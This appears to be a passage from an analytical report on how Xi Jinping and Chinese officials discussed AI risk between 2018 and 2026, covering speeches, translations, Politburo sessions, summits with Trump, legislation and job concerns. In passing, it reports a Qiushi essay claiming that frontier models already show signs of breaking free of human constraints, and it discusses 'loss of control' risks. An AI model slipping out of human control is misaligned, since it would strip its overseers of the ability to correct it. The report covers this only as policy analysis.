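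Zheng, the 2025 lecturer, has called AI a double-edged sword and said that people have used technology in ways that "even cause disasters for humanity". He has also asked for help from philosophy and law in dealing with the risks. But he made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, and has moved into robotics and industrial automation, which suits Xi's emphasis on applications. Toner and Concordia's newsletter therefore interpreted the choice of Zheng differently, as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the large general-purpose models then at the forefront of the field.

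The choice of lecturers is weak evidence, because party officials shape the lecture in advance. Zheng had been a university president, a chief scientist in a major state technology programme and a delegate to three party congresses. Those credentials would explain the invitation even if nobody had considered his opinions on risk.

### Where the phrase "public good" came from

Singer thought Xi had borrowed the term "global public good" from international statements on AI safety. His example was the 2024 Venice statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists who worry about extreme risks from AI.

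ChinaTalk describes a plausible way the idea could have reached Xi through Xue Lan, the lead author of a report that called AI safety a "global public good". Xue belonged to the group behind the Venice statement and has lectured at three study sessions, though not on AI. But the article also gives two objections to treating Xi's phrase as the same idea.

The scientists were referring to safety, which is a public good because every country benefits when one reduces the risk of a disaster that could spread across borders. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, in a paragraph about spreading the technology to developing countries. According to ChinaTalk, the most natural interpretation is that common rules would make it easier for those countries to adopt Chinese AI.

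The other objection is that the scientists wrote "global" where Xi said "international" (国际), which may cover only dealings between particular countries. The author's cynical paraphrase is that countries that work with China on AI will get a good deal. The author also calls Xinhua's English version, which uses "global", a mistranslation.

The first objection is much stronger, since Xi's subject is clear from the sentence. The second has some merit, because Xi used the Chinese word for "global" (全球) elsewhere in the same paragraph and could have used it here. Xinhua's translators, though, apparently saw no important difference. Xi or his drafters may well have picked up the phrase from Xue's circle, but they used it to make a different point, so it is poor evidence that Xi shares the scientists' fears.

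ChinaTalk also sees a resemblance between the three systems and AI safety research. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the new China AI Safety and Development Association circulated documents about "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic risks. The resemblance is real, but Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms and in a February 2025 revision of China's national emergency plan, so Xi's drafters could have taken the wording from ordinary emergency management.

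### A theory of policy cycles

Three months after the session, Singer and Sheehan (2025) proposed a more general explanation in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They argued that Beijing's policy moves in cycles, with Chinese leaders loosening control and using technology to promote growth when they feel technologically weak, then tightening it again when they feel strong.

They divide the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 China saw itself as catching up, and it regulated AI lightly while investors put in large sums. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

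By 2020 Chinese companies dominated facial recognition, and many in the party thought the country had largely caught up with the United States. The government then cracked down on technology companies, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion, and introduced rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 ended the belief that China had largely caught up, in a year when its economic growth fell to 3.1 percent. In April 2023 regulators proposed requiring developers of generative AI to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July were softer.

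DeepSeek's success opened the fourth period. It was a hard case for the theory because technological confidence and economic growth, the two main influences on policy, now favored opposite policies. China's strong models should have led to tighter control, but its weak economy was a reason to leave companies alone. Venture capital for Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier, and a shortage of high-end chips threatened to delay DeepSeek's next model.

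Singer and Sheehan found early signs of tighter control. Provincial officials reportedly screened people who wanted to invest in DeepSeek, and some of its employees reportedly handed in their passports. Regulators also adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. But Singer and Sheehan did not predict whether the desire for control would outweigh the need for growth.

Their history is less regular than the theory suggests. In the first period, growth was steady at about 6.5 percent while China still felt behind in technology, so the two influences partly conflicted then too. Regulation stayed light, which might mean technological confidence matters more than growth. They also use "control" to cover much more than safety, especially power over companies and over what the public reads. Beijing could tighten both without addressing AI systems that behave dangerously.

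The theory fits what Xinhua published better than what Xi said. The 2018 readout came during a period of light regulation and covered risk within a paragraph on public services, while the 2025 readout came as confidence was returning and gave risk its own paragraph. But Xi had raised many of the same concerns in the parts of the 2018 speech that Xinhua left out. If there is a cycle, it may affect how prominently the party publicises his concerns more than whether he has them.

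## Xi's statements since April 2025 and what followed them

Half of Xi's April 2025 paragraph on risk soon became part of national planning. On 23 October 2025 the party's Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, the committee calls for stronger AI governance and better "laws, regulations, policy systems, application norms, and ethical guidelines". Xi had given officials the same list, in the same order, in April.

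The passage omits the unprecedented risks, the systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and the formula "safe, reliable and controllable". Its sentence on governance comes near the end of an item on digital development, after a call to carry out "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the whole economy. An official who read only this passage would learn that AI needed rules, but not what dangers the rules were meant to prevent.

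In his January 2026 speech on future industries, Xi warned of ethical breaches, misuse of data and technology getting out of control. He was talking about emerging technologies in general, and he wanted regulation that still left them room to grow.

### The keynote in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. Xinhua published the whole speech in Chinese and English the same day, which makes it better evidence than the study sessions on AI. But it was a diplomatic speech, written partly for foreign governments that China wanted to win over.

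Early in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) put four questions to humanity: how people should get along with machines that have begun to think, how they can stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit from AI when the divide keeps widening. The first question is the unusual one, but his answer to it, that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity", was rather conventional.

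He then made four points. In the first, on growth, he called AI a new engine of the world economy and encouraged open-source development. In the second, on safety, he asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He also asked them to set up laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and keep AI "always under human control". The other two points were about cultural diversity and global governance.

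Xi had asked for the same three systems in April 2025, when he was instructing Chinese officials, but the keynote was addressed to every government. He also added misuse and human control, which were not in the April passage. Human control is the more important addition, because Xi had not repeated the Global AI Governance Initiative's clause on it when he launched the Initiative in 2023, and now he used the phrase himself. The keynote is milder in one respect, since Xi applied the word "unprecedented" only to the pace of innovation, not to the risks, and spoke of "challenges to governance" that accompany great opportunities.

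The official English also sounds more concerned with safety than the Chinese. In a passage on China's own policy, Xi said that it gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重), a standard phrase. The translators wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal weight given to development. They also translated the Chinese for "safe, reliable and controllable" as "safe, secure and controllable".

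The same passage repeats the April list of laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines almost word for word. Xi then made a new comparison, likening AI to a fine steed that should run both fast and steadily. He also reported that the core industries of China's "smart economy" had passed 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan set that figure as a target for 2030, although it may not cover exactly the same industries.

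### "Loss of control"

Xi's most discussed line on risk comes at the end of the keynote. He said that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve "measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施). The line is sometimes dated 19 July because Xinhua quoted it in a commentary that day, but Xi said it in Shanghai on 17 July.

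Rebecca Arcesati of Merics, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She thought it probably referred to AI systems misbehaving. The Chinese word (失控) does not specify who loses control of what, so Xi could also have meant AI developing faster than regulators can manage. Her reading is the more natural one, since Xi had already said in the same speech that AI should stay under human control. But she found no clear sign that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the sense that AI safety researchers do, and one line in a closing passage is not enough to show that they do.

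Arcesati saw the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) as a possible hint that Xi was worried about flaws in how developers design models, because an inherent risk comes from the system and not from its user. Xinhua's commentary explains the phrase more blandly, giving technology ethics, data security and regulation as examples. It goes on to describe the dangers of biased algorithms, filter bubbles and the abuse of personal data. It refers once to AI slipping out of control and turning against human welfare, without elaborating. The commentary may miss Xi's point, but it is the explanation the party chose to give readers.

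Discussion elsewhere at the conference was more practical. Samm Sacks of New America, who also wrote for DigiChina's forum, attended sessions on governing AI agents. Participants asked whether an agent should have legal status and liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal so that officials could monitor them. These questions concern control over AI systems, but mostly the ordinary kind that regulators have over cars or medicines.

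Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She wrote that leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing, but Xi had now given it a prominent place. She attributed the change to China's progress. In her account, officials thought the dangers of the most capable systems were distant while Chinese models lagged, but now that the models are close to the frontier, China needs to show foreign governments and scientists that it shares their concerns if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

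Xi had also raised the subject at home, so diplomacy cannot fully explain this. Speaking to the Politburo in January, he mentioned technology getting out of control. On 8 July he spoke to a national meeting of scientists, and Lu noticed that he gave AI safety more attention than before. But in the same speech, Xi put AI first among the frontier fields in which he wanted major national research projects.

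### Stronger language in the party's journal

*Qiushi* also publishes essays by other authors, and some go further than Xi has. The day before the keynote, it published one that, according to Arcesati, defined human control broadly enough to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. That is a larger worry than a faulty model, but it differs from the fear that a superintelligence will wipe people out.

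A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, said that the most advanced models were already showing signs of breaking free of human constraints. It also said that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might endanger humanity's survival. In a comment that appears in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan judged that no outlet in China with that much authority had used stronger language on existential risk.

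The essay is not a statement by Xi, who has not said anything as strong under his own name, but it shows that the party was willing to put the idea before its officials. It also goes further than Lu Chuanying's essay of early 2025 by saying that the escape from human constraints has begun.

### Security, trade and the new organisation

Xi ended his point on safety in Shanghai by saying that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and should not place their own security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported this for the Associated Press as a rebuke to the United States over its limits on sharing technology. The complaint takes up about a quarter of the paragraph on safety, and Xi evidently considers China's right to buy chips part of AI safety.

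China's own policy is hard to reconcile with the complaint. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and listed preventing misuse as one aim. Arcesati had asked in July whether talk of such controls came from concern about alignment or about losing know-how to foreigners. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. That exemption would make little sense if the main fear were misuse of dangerous models, so concern about losing know-how seems the better explanation.

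Xi made specific offers to developing countries. China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would build centres for AI applications with six groups of countries, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS. It would also bring MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings, into use in 30 countries. None of these pledges concerns the safety of AI models.

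He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization had been created, based in Shanghai. Geopolitechs reported that the Chinese government had proposed it at the 2025 conference. Xi called it a response to the Global South and predicted that it would be a milestone in the history of AI.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described the organisation as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thought it more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such bodies, which had mostly done poorly, because many countries cannot afford the best American models. But she wanted to see a broader range of members before she was convinced. Johanna Costigan, now an editor at DigiChina, agreed that it would appeal to countries without leading AI companies, but doubted that Beijing would keep its promises of equality and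 cultural diversity. For example, she found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model that Taiwan is building on its own data and in traditional characters.

### The talks with Trump and the APEC remarks

Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing in May 2026, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September talks, according to the Chinese readout, Xi described both countries as AI powers that compete but have even more scope to cooperate. He wanted each to develop its strengths without putting up defences against the other. He proposed continuing their dialogue on AI, discussing its risks and benefits, and working together against misuse. He also said people must keep control of the technology.

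At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The incident channel is close to the emergency response Xi had been asking for since April 2025, and is the first part of that response to involve another country.

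The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but nothing in the Chinese readouts suggests that Xi adopted it. In the November readout, Trump proposes cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), while Xi says "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) throughout. The name of the dialogue is therefore not evidence that Xi expects machines far more capable than people.

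In Shenzhen, on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. In the Chinese readout, this is one sentence at the end of a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal immigrants and telephone fraud. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on basic limits for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the readout records no such agreement, only an intention to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

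Earlier the same day Xi had chaired the summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. In his speech there, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged members to "encourage the broad application of AI". He named no risks, but within hours he was warning Trump about safety. The occasion explains this difference better than a return to his priorities of 2018 would. APEC exists to promote trade and growth, and Xi seems to treat safety as a matter for talks with Washington and for meetings about AI itself.

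### Laws and tests

Xi told officials in April 2025 to speed up work on AI laws. In a July 2026 commentary, Xinhua listed what China had done: an amended Cybersecurity Law that covers AI for the first time, special rules for deepfakes and generative AI, and standards on ethics. The rules on generative AI date from 2023, so only part of the list is a response to his instruction. Nothing on the list gives an agency the power to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release.

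A general AI law, which had dropped off the agenda in 2024, was apparently still some way off. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Xi had asked for much the same thing eighteen months earlier.

For now, officials seem to favour light regulation. After the Politburo called for better AI governance in the spring of 2026, a commentary in Economic Daily, a state newspaper, recommended regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products on a limited scale and regulators tolerate some mistakes. It called for stricter rules in high-risk fields such as data security and finance, and looser ones for mature technology. The commentary acknowledged that nobody can fully see how AI models reach their decisions, but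 made no proposal aimed at the most capable models.

The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagreed somewhat about what would come next. Lu noted that China still concentrates on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on the large models they run on. Schaefer expected the keynote to lead quickly to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

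Open-source models will be a good test of her forecast. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, and no emergency response system can reach all of them. Schaefer noted that Xi endorsed open source even though this risk grows as models become more powerful. She saw a strategic reason for his endorsement, since the popularity of free Chinese models gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, timed the announcement of its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference.

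### Adoption and the worry about jobs

The government has pushed hardest on adoption. Singer (2025) drew attention to its goal of 90 percent AI adoption and, in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, called the effort a "grand AI experiment". He thought China might be the first country to deal with the disruption that such rapid adoption brings to work and society, and advised Western governments to learn from what goes wrong.

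Worry about that disruption has grown faster than worry about catastrophe, at least among policy advisers. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen of them to rank seven risks from AI over the next decade. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks, including catastrophic risk. Sheehan warns that the survey is small and unscientific, but he sees the same trend in official documents.

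The AI+ plan of 2025 calls for assessments of how AI applications might affect employment, and a standards group soon issued voluntary guidance on conducting them. The final Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits the government to dealing with AI's effects on employment. A labour arbitrator in Beijing ruled that a company may not dismiss a worker merely because AI can do the job. Sheehan thinks the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow the transition and gain time.

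These steps are more specific than anything the government has done about loss of control. They also address a harm that Xi named in 2018. Sheehan doubts that the response will include much financial support for people who lose their jobs, because Xi firmly opposes generous welfare. In a 2021 speech, Xi criticised Latin American governments for creating "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes".
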